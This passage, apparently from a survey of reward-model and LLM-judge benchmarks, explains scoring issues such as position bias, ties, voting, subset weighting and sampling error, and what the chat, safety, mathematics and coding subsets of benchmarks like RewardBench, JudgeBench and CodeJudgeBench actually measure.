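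JudgeBench uses a slightly more lenient version of position-consistent accuracy. A judge gets credit if it picks the correct response in both orders, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. A judge that chose at random between the first response, the second response and a tie would score 33%, because it would pick the correct response twice with probability 1/9, and once alongside a tie with probability 2/9.

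Tan and colleagues compare their results with a chance level of 50%, which is right for scalar reward models but too high for generative judges that guess afresh on every call. Such guessing would score about 25%, so GPT-4o's 50.9% with the short prompt is about twice chance. JudgeLM-7B, a judge trained on preference data, scored 25.1%, about the same as guessing. PandaLM, another trained judge, scored 13.1%. Strong position bias or frequent ties could produce a score that low, so it doesn't show that PandaLM prefers wrong answers.

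### Ties and duplicate responses

If a judge may declare a tie, the tester has to decide how to score ties, and that choice can change which judge scores higher. Usami and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B judge 102 pairs from RewardBench 2 in both orders, once with neutral instructions and once with stricter ones. The stricter instructions made it declare far more ties.

| | Neutral instructions | Strict instructions |
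|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 168 | 120 |
| Ties | 1 | 67 |
| Wrong verdicts | 35 | 16 |
| Invalid outputs | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy if ties count as wrong | 82.4% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy if ties earn half a point | 82.6% | 75.2% |
| Accuracy on decided pairs only | 82.8% | 88.2% |

The strict version is clearly worse by the first two rules and better by the third. Penalising ties makes sense for best-of-N selection, where the system must return something. If a person reviews the undecided cases, the strict version might be preferable because it makes fewer than half as many wrong choices. Reporting the raw counts lets readers apply their own rule.

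Benchmark items always have a better response, so they can't show whether a judge reports a difference where none exists. Usami and colleagues tested this by presenting the same response twice and counting how often the judge named a winner. They call such a preference "dark current", after the signal a light sensor gives in the dark. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B named no winner in 102 duplicate pairs, with either neutral or strict instructions. In a later test of other models, gpt-oss-120b named a winner in two of 102 pairs with neutral instructions and in none with strict ones.

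Finding no false preferences in 102 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.9%. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^{102}$, which falls to 5% at $p \approx 0.029$. For gpt-oss-120b, which had two false preferences, the corresponding upper limit is 6.0%.

The false preference rate also depends on the kind of duplicate. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B correctly declared a tie on all 40 duplicates of ordinary text, but named a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or blank responses. Pooling them gives a false preference rate of 67%, which isn't accurate for either kind. A developer whose pipeline removes empty or blank responses can ignore the second result.

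A poor judge can also pass the duplicate test. A judge that always declared a tie would pass every time, and the strict version of Qwen2.5-32B passed despite choosing correctly only 58.8% of the time. The test doesn't rule out position bias either. The same version was right 46.1% of the time in one order and 71.6% in the other, although Usami and colleagues caution that effects of earlier calls or changes in the serving software could have contributed to the difference.

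Position bias is easier to see in pairs of different responses that are equally good. Usami and colleagues made 60 such pairs by writing two differently worded responses that met the same checklist of requirements. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner every time, and on 58 pairs it picked the same position in both orders. Qwen2.5-14B picked a winner almost as often, but on 27 pairs it picked the same response in both orders, so many of its false preferences concerned the wording. Averaging the results from both orders would cancel most of Llama's false preferences but leave Qwen's 27 in place.

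### One verdict or several

A generative judge that samples its text can give different verdicts on the same comparison, so a tester may ask several times and take the majority. Su and colleagues mention an earlier judge that uses voting in this way. Whether voting helps depends on how the errors are spread over the items. If a judge is right with probability 0.7 on every item and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five is right with probability

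$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2+\binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3+0.7^5\approx 0.84$$

Suppose another judge is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of the items and 0.4 on the rest. Its single-verdict accuracy is also 70%. With five votes, its accuracy rises to 99% on the easier items but falls from 40% to 32% on the harder ones, so its overall accuracy is only 72%. Voting makes the judge's verdicts more consistent, which raises accuracy on items it usually gets right and lowers it on items it usually gets wrong.

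Voting over repeated verdicts doesn't help a judge that gives the same output every time, and it does little to reduce position bias if every vote uses the same response order. Splitting the votes between the two orders is better. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, one verdict in each order takes 700 calls, and five in each order takes 3,500. Longer reasoning may be a more effective use of the extra computation. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% on JudgeBench at its low reasoning setting and 80.9% at its high one. A voted score should be labeled as such, since it isn't comparable with a score from single verdicts.

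### Best-of-four accuracy and the Ties score

Five of RewardBench 2's six domains use best-of-four accuracy, the share of prompts on which the judge ranks the chosen response above all three rejected ones. The three comparisons aren't quite independent because they all involve the same chosen response, but the earlier figure of 73% for a judge that wins each comparison with probability 0.9 assumed that they were.

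For random scores, treating the three comparisons as independent would give a best-of-four accuracy of $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$, half the true chance level of 25%. For the judge that gets 90% of individual comparisons right, best-of-four accuracy could be anywhere from 70%, if it never makes two errors on the same prompt, to 90%, if it gets all three comparisons wrong whenever it gets one wrong. Pairwise and best-of-four scores therefore can't be converted exactly into each other.

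For the Ties domain, Malik and colleagues combine two conditions into a weighted score. The first is that every correct answer must outscore every incorrect one. The second is that the margin between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. With $C$ for the correct answers and $W$ for the wrong ones, and taking the margin between the closest two, the conditions are

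$$\min_{C} r > \max_{W} r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{C} r-\max_{W} r \;>\; \max_{C} r-\min_{C} r$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, and a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6, "blue" 4.2 and "brown" 3.0. The margin between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the wrong one is 1.2, and the correct answers span 0.8, so the model meets both conditions. If it gave "red" 6.0, the span would be 1.8, which is larger than the margin, and the model would fail the second condition. A policy trained on those rewards would gain more by switching from "blue" to "red" than by correcting "brown" to "blue", and might end up always answering "red".

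Chance levels in this domain depend on the number of answers. Random scores would rank a single correct answer above three wrong ones 1 time in 4, and all seven correct answers above three wrong ones 1 time in 120.

### Averaging over subsets

RewardBench 2's overall score is the plain average of its six domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. Weighting each domain by its number of items instead reverses the order of two models in the current version of the results published by Malik and colleagues.

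| Domain | Items | Gemini 2.5 Flash | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 67.4 | 78.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 57.5 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 85.2 | 70.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 90.9 | 95.8 |
| Focus | 495 | 84.1 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 102 | 80.9 | 83.2 |
| **Average, domains equal** | | **77.7** | **76.7** |
| **Average, weighted by items** | | **79.1** | **83.0** |

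Gemini's advantage is in instruction following and mathematics, which make up a third of the average when domains count equally but only 18% of the items. The effect of weighting is more striking for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which leads the QRM model by 2.8 points when domains count equally but trails it by 2.6 points when items count equally.

JudgeBench's overall score counts every pair equally, so larger subsets have more influence. With the longer prompt, Llama-3.1-405B leads GPT-4o by 199 correct pairs to 198. If the four subsets counted equally, GPT-4o would lead by 59.8% to 57.4%.

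Neither method is correct in general. The number of items in a subset mostly reflects how many were left after filtering, and equal weights are appropriate only if a developer cares about each domain equally. If the judge's intended workload is known, it's better to weight each domain by its share of that workload.

Under either weighting, the average can hide a weak subset, as it did for the Skywork model mentioned earlier. Usami and colleagues ran a larger test with 485 items from RewardBench 2. Under strict instructions, a version of Qwen3.5-35B agreed with the labels in 79.7% of comparisons and passed their overall threshold, but it agreed in only 37.7% on precise instruction following.

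### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of possible comparisons, and a judge's score would vary somewhat on another sample of the same kind. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ items, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On the 160 items in precise instruction following, a score of 40% has an interval of ±7.6 points, so it's compatible with about 32% to 48%. On JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, GPT-4o's 59.5% has an interval of ±14.8 points. $n$ is the number of pairs even if the judge evaluated each pair in both orders, because the two verdicts are not independent. Counting 320 verdicts instead of 160 items would shrink the first interval to ±5.4 points without adding new comparisons.

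The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini got all 42 coding pairs right, so the formula gives an interval of zero width. An exact binomial calculation puts the lower limit at about 92%.

Overall scores are uncertain too. If we treat the Ties score as an ordinary proportion, the equal-weight averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the QRM model each have an interval of about ±2.2 points, so Gemini's 1.0-point lead could easily be due to chance. With item weighting, the QRM model leads by 3.9 points, which is larger than the interval for the difference, about ±2.3 points.

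Two judges tested on the same items can be compared more precisely by looking only at the items on which one is right and the other wrong. Suppose one judge gets 80 of 160 items right and another gets 64. If they had seen separate sets of items, the difference of 10 points would have an interval of ±10.8 and could be chance. But suppose they saw the same items, and the first judge alone was right on 24 while the second alone was right on 8. The interval is then

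$$\pm\,\frac{1.96}{160}\sqrt{24+8-\frac{(24-8)^2}{160}} \approx \pm 6.8 \text{ points}$$

and the first judge is better by somewhere between 3 and 17 points. This calculation needs the verdict on every item, which is a good reason to publish those along with the averages.

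## What chat, instruction-following and safety subsets measure

Benchmarks' chat subsets don't all test the same skill. Among the top 20 open models in Lambert and colleagues' 2024 ranking, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the lowest score on RewardBench's Chat section (81.6%) and the second-highest on Chat Hard (68.6%). On RM-Bench's chat domain it scored 78.6%, the highest in that benchmark's top 20.

A preference for plain text probably explains much of this. Across all of RM-Bench, SOLAR was right on 69.4% of the hard comparisons, where the worse response is more elaborate, but on only 57.5% of the easy ones. A model with this preference loses points wherever the better response tends to be longer.

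### What makes the chosen response better

RewardBench's Chat section mostly tests general quality. In 290 of its 358 pairs, a stronger model wrote the chosen response and a weaker model wrote the rejected one. The other 68 pairs come from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with answers scored out of 10. Each matches an answer scored 10 with one scored 1, or an answer scored 9 with one scored between 2 and 5. Quality gaps this wide are easy to detect, and 18 of the 20 leading models in 2024 scored above 90% on the section.

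Chat Hard tests whether a judge prefers an answer to the question asked over a polished answer to a different one. Of its 456 pairs, 319 come from the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the rejected response may answer a similar but different prompt or be one that GPT-4 wrote to be unhelpful. One reward model built on Mistral 7B scored 97.8% on Chat but 50.7% on Chat Hard, about the same as guessing.

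The Focus subset of RewardBench 2 extends the same idea to ordinary user requests, using rejected responses that answer a slightly altered prompt. Malik and colleagues checked by hand that this method worked, but they did not check every item. If an alteration was too small, the "rejected" response could still be a good answer to the original prompt.

In the Factuality subset, some responses come from models answering normally, and others from models told to make subtle errors. GPT-4o first sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. They found that reward models had more trouble with errors made in normal answers than with errors made on instruction.

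RM-Bench's chat domain contains only requested errors, which may make it easier. It is also small. Liu, Yao and colleagues started with 519 factual prompts but kept only those that passed the annotators' checks. They report 183 remaining prompts in the text but 129 in the table of statistics. With 129 prompts, a score of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 percentage points.

An experiment by Malik and colleagues shows that Focus and Factuality measure different skills. They trained reward models from the same starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on two preference datasets. The best model trained on the Tulu data scored 75.4% on Factuality and 76.2% on Focus. With the Skywork data, the scores were 62.5% on Factuality and 92.3% on Focus. Training on both datasets produced a model that did well on both subsets, scoring 74.3% on Factuality and 90.7% on Focus.

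PPE uses human votes to measure how often a judge agrees with a crowd, and Frick and colleagues leave out ties when they compute accuracy. Different types of judge score almost the same on this test. In the original results, GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of the votes and the scalar model Athene-RM-70B with 66.6%.

### A plain answer against a polished one

Suppose a user asks, "Which planet has the shortest day? Answer in one sentence." The short response is "Jupiter, which turns once in just under ten hours." The long response has a heading and a bulleted list. It says that Saturn has the shortest day, turning once in about 10.7 hours, that Earth takes 24 hours and Venus about 243 Earth days, and that the giant planets spin faster than the rocky ones.

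The short response is better because only it answers the question correctly. A judge that favors length or formatting will still pick the long one. A judge that adds up true statements may also pick it, since the long response contains four true statements and one false one, while the short response contains only two true ones. Subtracting a point for the error still leaves the long response ahead by three to two. The judge has to give the false statement more weight than the others because it is the answer to the question.

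A judge can also fail in a subtler way, by checking only whether the long response is consistent with itself. The response's figures are accurate, and 10.7 hours is the shortest time on its list, but the list leaves out Jupiter. A judge that works out its own answer before reading the responses is more likely to notice the omission.

Small changes to the example turn it into a test of a different skill.

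| The long response... | Better response | Where benchmarks test this |
|---|---|---|
| names Saturn | Short | Factuality, RM-Bench chat |
| explains how long each planet's year lasts | Short | Focus, Chat Hard |
| names Jupiter, but in three paragraphs | Short | Precise instruction following |
| names Jupiter, and the user set no length limit | Whichever the user prefers | PPE votes |

In the last row, a judge that favors detail might well agree with most voters, so this preference can raise its score on one chat subset and lower it on another.

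### Following precise instructions

In the third row, the long response is true and on topic but breaks a rule. Each prompt in RewardBench 2's precise instruction following subset has four responses from the same model, only one of which meets the constraint. If the responses came from different models, a judge might have to choose between a poor response that obeys the constraint and an excellent one that ignores it, and it isn't obvious which should win. For the same reason, Malik and colleagues removed constraints that ruin the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

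Precise instruction following was by far the hardest subset in 2025. Of the 25 models in the original results, 21 scored below 45% on it, where guessing gives 25%, while 13 scored above 90% on Focus or Safety. The table shows four of these models.

| Model | Type | Factuality | Precise instruction following | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 82.9 | 39.7 | 87.3 | 73.4 |
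| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative | 73.3 | 54.4 | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Scalar | 68.8 | 45.0 | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Scalar | 76.7 | 37.5 | 96.9 | 91.7 |

GPT-4.1 had the best Factuality score of all 25 models but one of the three worst Focus scores, while URM had the best Focus score and was middling on Factuality. Nine of the ten models that scored above 90% on Focus were scalar models, but the only three above 45% on precise instruction following were generative judges. A plausible reason for the generative judges' lead there is that they can count words or check for a banned letter step by step, whereas a scalar model has to produce its score in a single pass.

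Scores have since risen a lot. The criteria-based judge mentioned earlier reached 81.9% in 2026. Newer subset scores can be harder to interpret because some papers test on only part of a subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sets aside 100 items from each domain except Ties to develop its judging method. That leaves 60 items for testing precise instruction following, so a score of 80% has an uncertainty interval of ±10 points.

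Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, found that judges comparing this subset's responses in pairs were close to saturating it. They also thought it too narrow because it covers only single-turn conversations and constraints that a program can check. Their benchmark has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each, including some on style and social situation. Some constraints appear earlier in a conversation or in a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model.

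For most instructions, two people checked each response against each constraint. Let $j_{uk}$ be 1 if response $u$ meets constraint $k$, and 0 if it doesn't. Response $v$ counts as better than response $u$ only if

$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk}\ \text{for every } k \qquad\text{and}\qquad j_{vk} > j_{uk}\ \text{for at least one } k$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a formal tone, three bullet points and under 100 words. Response A meets the first two constraints, B only the tone, and C only the word limit. A is better than B, but A and C can't be ranked, because nobody has said whether the word limit matters more than the tone and bullet points together. These relations form a preference graph, which has on average about 11 relations among seven responses. Annotators then removed doubtful relations, such as those where the losing response was better written, and kept 71.2%.

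A judge ranks all the responses to an instruction, and the score is Kendall's correlation. When there are no ties, this is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Guessing gives 0 on average, and 0.6 means about 80% of pairs are in the right order. Wen and colleagues tested general language models with and without a checklist of the constraints, but tested specialised reward models only without the checklist.

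| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | – | 0.133 |
| RRM-32B (trained reasoning judge) | – | 0.072 |

The Skywork model ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly, although a closely related model scores 96.0% on RM-Bench. Skill at ignoring style evidently doesn't make a model good at checking several requirements. The checklist helps every general model in the table, which suggests that part of the difficulty is finding the constraints in a long prompt.

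Judges miss violations even when they are given the list of constraints. Wen and colleagues report separate F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for constraints that a response met and for those it broke. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.840 on the met constraints and 0.251 on the broken ones. A judge that approved everything would score roughly 0.85 on the met constraints, because responses met 74.6% of all constraints. On broken constraints, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681 and people scored 0.744.

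### Long responses

Most of the responses in these benchmarks are short enough to read in a minute or two. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses longer ones, with subsets for question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. In the chat subset, chosen responses average 2,286 tokens and rejected ones 1,719.

Outside mathematics, language models labeled the responses. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen response beat all three rejected ones. GPT-4o agrees with only 59.1% of the chat labels when it directly picks the best of the four responses. Scoring against explicit criteria seems to give quite different results from picking the best response directly, even with the same model.

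The two leading judges, the small scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4.1, have nearly equal averages (74.9% and 74.6%) but opposite strengths. The Skywork model leads on question answering by 87.5% to 58.0%, and GPT-4.1 leads on answers from retrieved documents by 70.6% to 57.3%. Length may help some judges here, since chosen responses are longer on average in every subset. Huang and colleagues argue that detail is part of quality in long texts, which is reasonable, but it makes the benchmark a poor test for length bias.

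In a more controlled experiment on finding errors, rejected responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens contained false or harmful statements inserted at different points, while the chosen versions had similar but true or harmless statements at the same points. GPT-4o became less accurate as responses grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at either end. A Skywork scalar model handled long responses better, but was most accurate when the error came near the end. The experiment tested only two models, so other judges may behave differently. Still, a judge that does well on Factuality with short answers may miss the same kind of error in the middle of a report.

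### Safety labels encode a norm

In a safety subset, the right response may be to refuse or to help. RM-Bench includes "How to make a bomb?", where the chosen response refuses, and a question about killing an enemy in a video game, where the chosen response helps. Someone has to decide which requests to refuse, so a safety score measures agreement with those decisions.

Safety scores also depend on the balance between prompts that call for a refusal and prompts that deserve an answer. A judge that always preferred refusals would score 66% on RewardBench's safety section, where 490 of 740 pairs call for a refusal, and 64% on RM-Bench's. It would score close to 100% on RewardBench 2's safety subset, which combines one response that rightly declines, at least in part, with three that comply. Testing whether a judge favors refusing harmless requests therefore requires the prompts in the older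 benchmarks that deserve an answer.

Malik and colleagues left out several disputed categories and checked half of the items by hand, but some labels still depend on debatable norms. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) calls the label wrong on a request for a *Game of Thrones* script, where the chosen response refuses on copyright grounds and a rejected one offers a short fan-fiction outline. Many users would agree, though a company with a strict copyright policy might not.

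Training on other preferences can also make a judge worse at applying these norms. *VERA* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge whose score on RewardBench 2's safety subset fell from 81.4% to 50.4% after further training on general judgments and Chatbot Arena votes, with no safety objective. Such a drop would be unlikely to show up in PPE's votes, because Frick and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful conversations.

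### Whose preference counts

A response that suits most people may not suit the person who asked. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions from different users about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen response to satisfy the list and the rejected one to avoid it. In one case, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, and the rejected response covered only the technical side.

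Judges normally saw the question and the two responses but nothing about the user. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72.4% and 75.9% depending on the topic. These scores therefore measure little of a judge's skill at personalisation. They mostly show how often one user's wishes match what people generally like.

Differences in general quality probably helped too. Ma and colleagues describe the two responses as equally good except in how well they match the user's wishes, but on questions about society their annotators rated the chosen responses 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30.

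Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.8 to 99.1% with the user's list in the prompt, but this is less impressive because the same model had written the responses from those lists. Real users rarely supply such a list, so a judge would have to infer it from their past questions. Adding that history directly to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues instead trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely wishes, which brought accuracy back to the level without any history and often above it.

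## What mathematics and coding subsets measure

RewardBench reports a single Reasoning score for mathematics and code, but a judge can be good at one and poor at the other. JudgeBench scores them separately, and the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was right on 83.9% of its mathematics pairs but only 50.0% of its coding pairs, the same as guessing. Four of the five scalar models that Tan and colleagues tested scored 50.0% on code, and the fifth got two more of the 42 pairs right.

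In mathematics and coding, a calculation or a test can usually show which response is better, so the labels depend much less on taste than chat labels do. But every labeling method still accepts some bad responses as good.

### Where the labels come from

The simplest way to check a mathematics response is to compare its final answer with a known one, as JudgeBench and RM-Bench do. RewardBench's 447 mathematics pairs come from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition problems. Lambert and colleagues used each problem's reference solution as the chosen response and a wrong solution from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 as the rejected one.

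The 183 mathematics prompts in RewardBench 2 come from ordinary users, so they have no reference answers. Malik and colleagues sampled five responses from each of several models that are strong at mathematics and treated the most common answer as correct. They then used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to compare each response with that answer, because differences in units and rounding make exact matching unreliable. The smaller model also made mistakes, so they checked every item by hand.

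The manual check is important because models can make the same mistake. Suppose someone drives to a town at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h. The average speed is 48 km/h, since the slower leg takes longer. If most samples average the two speeds, the majority answer is 50, and a response with the correct answer of 48 is labeled as rejected.

Comparing final answers also ignores the steps that led to them. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a language model checked each step of 29 solutions that one trained model had written for AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. It found at least one wrong step in two solutions with right answers, and no wrong steps in four solutions with wrong answers. The checker probably missed some errors, so more than two of the right answers may rest on faulty reasoning.

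Labels for code usually come from unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected result. RewardBench has 984 coding pairs from HumanEvalPack, which supplies a working and a buggy version of 164 programs in each of six languages. RM-Bench also takes its coding prompts from HumanEvalPack, but it pairs a passing attempt by GPT-4o with a failing one, as JudgeBench does.

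Tests cover only the inputs their authors thought of. A program that fails on 2% of inputs passes ten randomly chosen tests with probability $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. With 100 tests, the probability falls to about 13%. Tests also don't measure whether anyone can read or maintain the program.

### A derivation with one wrong step

Suppose a prompt asks for all real numbers $x$ with $\sqrt{x+6}=x$. Squaring both sides gives $x^2-x-6=0$, or $(x-3)(x+2)=0$, so the candidates are 3 and −2. Three responses find these candidates and then finish differently.

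| Response | Last step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Substitutes both candidates into the original equation and keeps the one that works | 3 |
| B | Keeps both candidates | 3 and −2 |
| C | Drops −2 "because $x+6$ would be negative" | 3 |

In a pair of responses, A and B, A is the chosen one. B's algebra is correct until the last step, and its style doesn't reveal the mistake. The judge has to do some mathematics, but less than solving the problem would take. Substituting −2 gives 2 on the left side of the equation and −2 on the right, so −2 is not a solution.

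Response C reaches the right answer through a wrong step, since $-2+6$ is 4. A checker that reads only final answers would treat A and C as equally good. It would label C better than B, although each contains one wrong step. A judge that grades the reasoning might reasonably call the two a tie, and would lose credit for it.

### A function that fails on an edge case

Now suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list, and one response is this:

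```python
def largest(values):
    best = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > best:
            best = v
    return best
```

Lambert and colleagues note that many coding pairs in RewardBench differ by only one or two tokens. For example, an incorrect function for finding the largest number in a list might be identical to the correct one except that its second line reads `best = 0` instead of `best = values[0]`. It would correctly return 7 for [3, 7, 2], but for [−4, −1] it would return 0, which isn't in the list.

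To find the bug, the judge has to come up with a list of only negative numbers and trace or run the program with it. This is harder in one respect than checking the derivation, because the derivation's faulty step was written out, while the input that exposes this bug appears in neither the prompt nor the responses. If the benchmark's tests didn't include such a list either, the faulty function would pass, and a judge that detected the bug could lose a point for it.

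Judging either of these items takes more than factual knowledge. The chat item about the planet with the shortest day also had an error in a fluent response, but one fact about Jupiter is enough to judge it correctly.

### Judging compared with solving

Tan and colleagues tested the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They had models solve JudgeBench's problems, then compared the results with the same models' accuracy as judges.

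| Model | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

All four models did better at judging than at solving in mathematics, but worse at judging than at solving in coding. Tan and colleagues conclude that errors in mathematics are easier to spot than errors in code. Part of the advantage in mathematics may come from guessing, since a judge that guesses afresh on every call scores about 25%, while a guessed solution is almost never right. But guessing can't explain the coding results, because it raises judges' scores there too.

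This is probably because solving the problem first helps much less with code. The judging prompt told each model to write its own answer before comparing the responses. In mathematics, the judge can then look for the response whose final number matches its own. In coding, two correct programs may look very different, so the judge still has to work out whether each response does the same thing as its own program.

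Longer reasoning seems to help, especially on coding pairs. When OpenAI's o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, the number of pairs it judged correctly rose from 47 to 49 out of 56 in mathematics, and from 35 to all 42 in coding.

### The style shortcut in RewardBench's mathematics pairs

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, people wrote the chosen solutions and a language model wrote the rejected ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that the human solutions are shorter and less detailed because people often skip steps. A reward model that prefers brief solutions could therefore do well on these pairs without checking any mathematics. The pairs make up half of RewardBench's Reasoning score.

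They built another benchmark, RewardMATH, to remove this shortcut. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solution to each problem to read like a model's work, and the benchmark pairs it with nine wrong solutions. The wrong solutions come from a pool of 14 models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), which uses RewardMATH to test a reward based on a language model's own confidence. A judge gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones, so random scores would earn 10%.

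Because this rule is strict, RewardMATH also reports the mean reciprocal rank,

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

where $\text{rank}_i$ is the correct solution's position when the judge's scores for problem $i$ run from highest to lowest. A judge that always places the correct solution second gets 0% by the first measure but an MRR of 0.5. Random scores give an MRR of about 0.29.

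*AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of mathematics models and reward models, reports accuracy above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, while most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH. Some of this drop comes from the format, as it did for RewardBench 2. If errors were independent, a judge that wins 95% of single comparisons would beat all nine wrong solutions on only 63% of problems. The rest of the drop probably comes from the loss of the style cue and the more varied wrong solutions. Some reward models may also have trained on PRM800K, which would inflate their RewardBench scores.

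Kim, Kang and colleagues found that the rankings changed too. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b was among the best models on RewardBench, but on RewardMATH it scored below Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, the worst model on RewardBench. A model with only 1.4 billion parameters is unlikely to be unusually good at checking competition mathematics, so it may have relied on style to score well on RewardBench.

Most generative judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero on RewardMATH, which is worse than guessing. They rated the solutions one at a time and often gave all ten the same rating, and RewardMATH, unlike RewardBench 2, gives no credit for a tie for first place. The low scores therefore don't show that the judges preferred wrong solutions, but a judge that can't separate the solutions is useless for picking one.

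RewardMATH may not remove the style shortcut entirely. GPT-4 rewrote every correct solution, while many different models wrote the wrong ones, so a judge that recognises GPT-4's style still has an advantage. JudgeBench and RM-Bench avoid this by taking both responses in a mathematics pair from the same model.

### CodeJudgeBench

JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs are too few to compare judges closely. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 5,352 pairs in three tasks. In code generation, the judge picks the better of two programs for the same problem. In code repair, it picks the better of two attempts to fix a faulty program, and in unit test generation, the better of two tests. Earlier coding benchmarks for judges mostly covered only code generation.

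Jiang and colleagues tested 26 models, including general-purpose models, models tuned for code and models that reason before answering. On code generation, all the judges they compared scored substantially lower than on the coding items in earlier benchmarks. Relatively small reasoning models did better than much larger models that don't reason. Qwen3-8B, for example, beat some models with up to 70 billion parameters. This fits the JudgeBench results for o3-mini and suggests that a developer with a limited budget should try a small reasoning judge before a large non-reasoning one.

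In the same study, swapping the two responses, renaming variables and adding misleading comments all affected the judges' decisions, though none of these changes should affect the verdict. Every model showed significant instability. In the example above, someone could rename `best` to `x`, or add the comment "also handles negative numbers" to the faulty line. Neither change affects what the function returns, so the label stays the same. A judge that traced the program correctly would give the same verdict, so one that changes its verdict must be relying partly on names and comments.

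This makes the check easy to apply to other benchmarks. A tester can rename the variables in any set of coding pairs, rerun the judge and count how many verdicts change, without collecting new labels. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges for software engineering, concludes from earlier work that their decisions depend on the model, the task format and the prompt design, so the prompt also needs to stay fixed during the test.

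### What developers prefer

Programmers want more from code than that it passes the tests. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with choices that developers made while working. In one setting, an editor offered two completions for a piece of code and the developer picked one. In another, the developer highlighted code, described a change and chose between two edits. The third used coding conversations from Chatbot Arena. Each setting had at least 500 pairs.

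The best judges agreed with developers on 68.1% of code completions, 67.4% of chats and 56.1% of edits, where guessing gives 50%. These figures overstate the judges' accuracy because they leave out pairs on which the judge changed its verdict when the responses swapped places. Atla Selene 1, the best judge on chats by this measure, was only 24.4% accurate over all pairs, apparently because its verdict depended on the order of the responses in most of them.

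Developers also disagree with each other. On 30 pairs from each setting, the majority of a group of annotators agreed with the original developer on 83.3% of completions, 70.0% of chats and 66.7% of edits. Samples this small have uncertainty intervals of roughly ±13 to ±17 points, so it's hard to say how far the judges are from the best possible score, especially on edits.

To find out why judges and developers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues had a language model compare the responses in each pair on criteria such as clarity and error handling. They fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's. If a criterion had a larger coefficient in the judge's model, the judge gave it more weight than developers did. The weights differed significantly for eight criteria. In code completion, judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code works and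 less to whether it is clear. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones.

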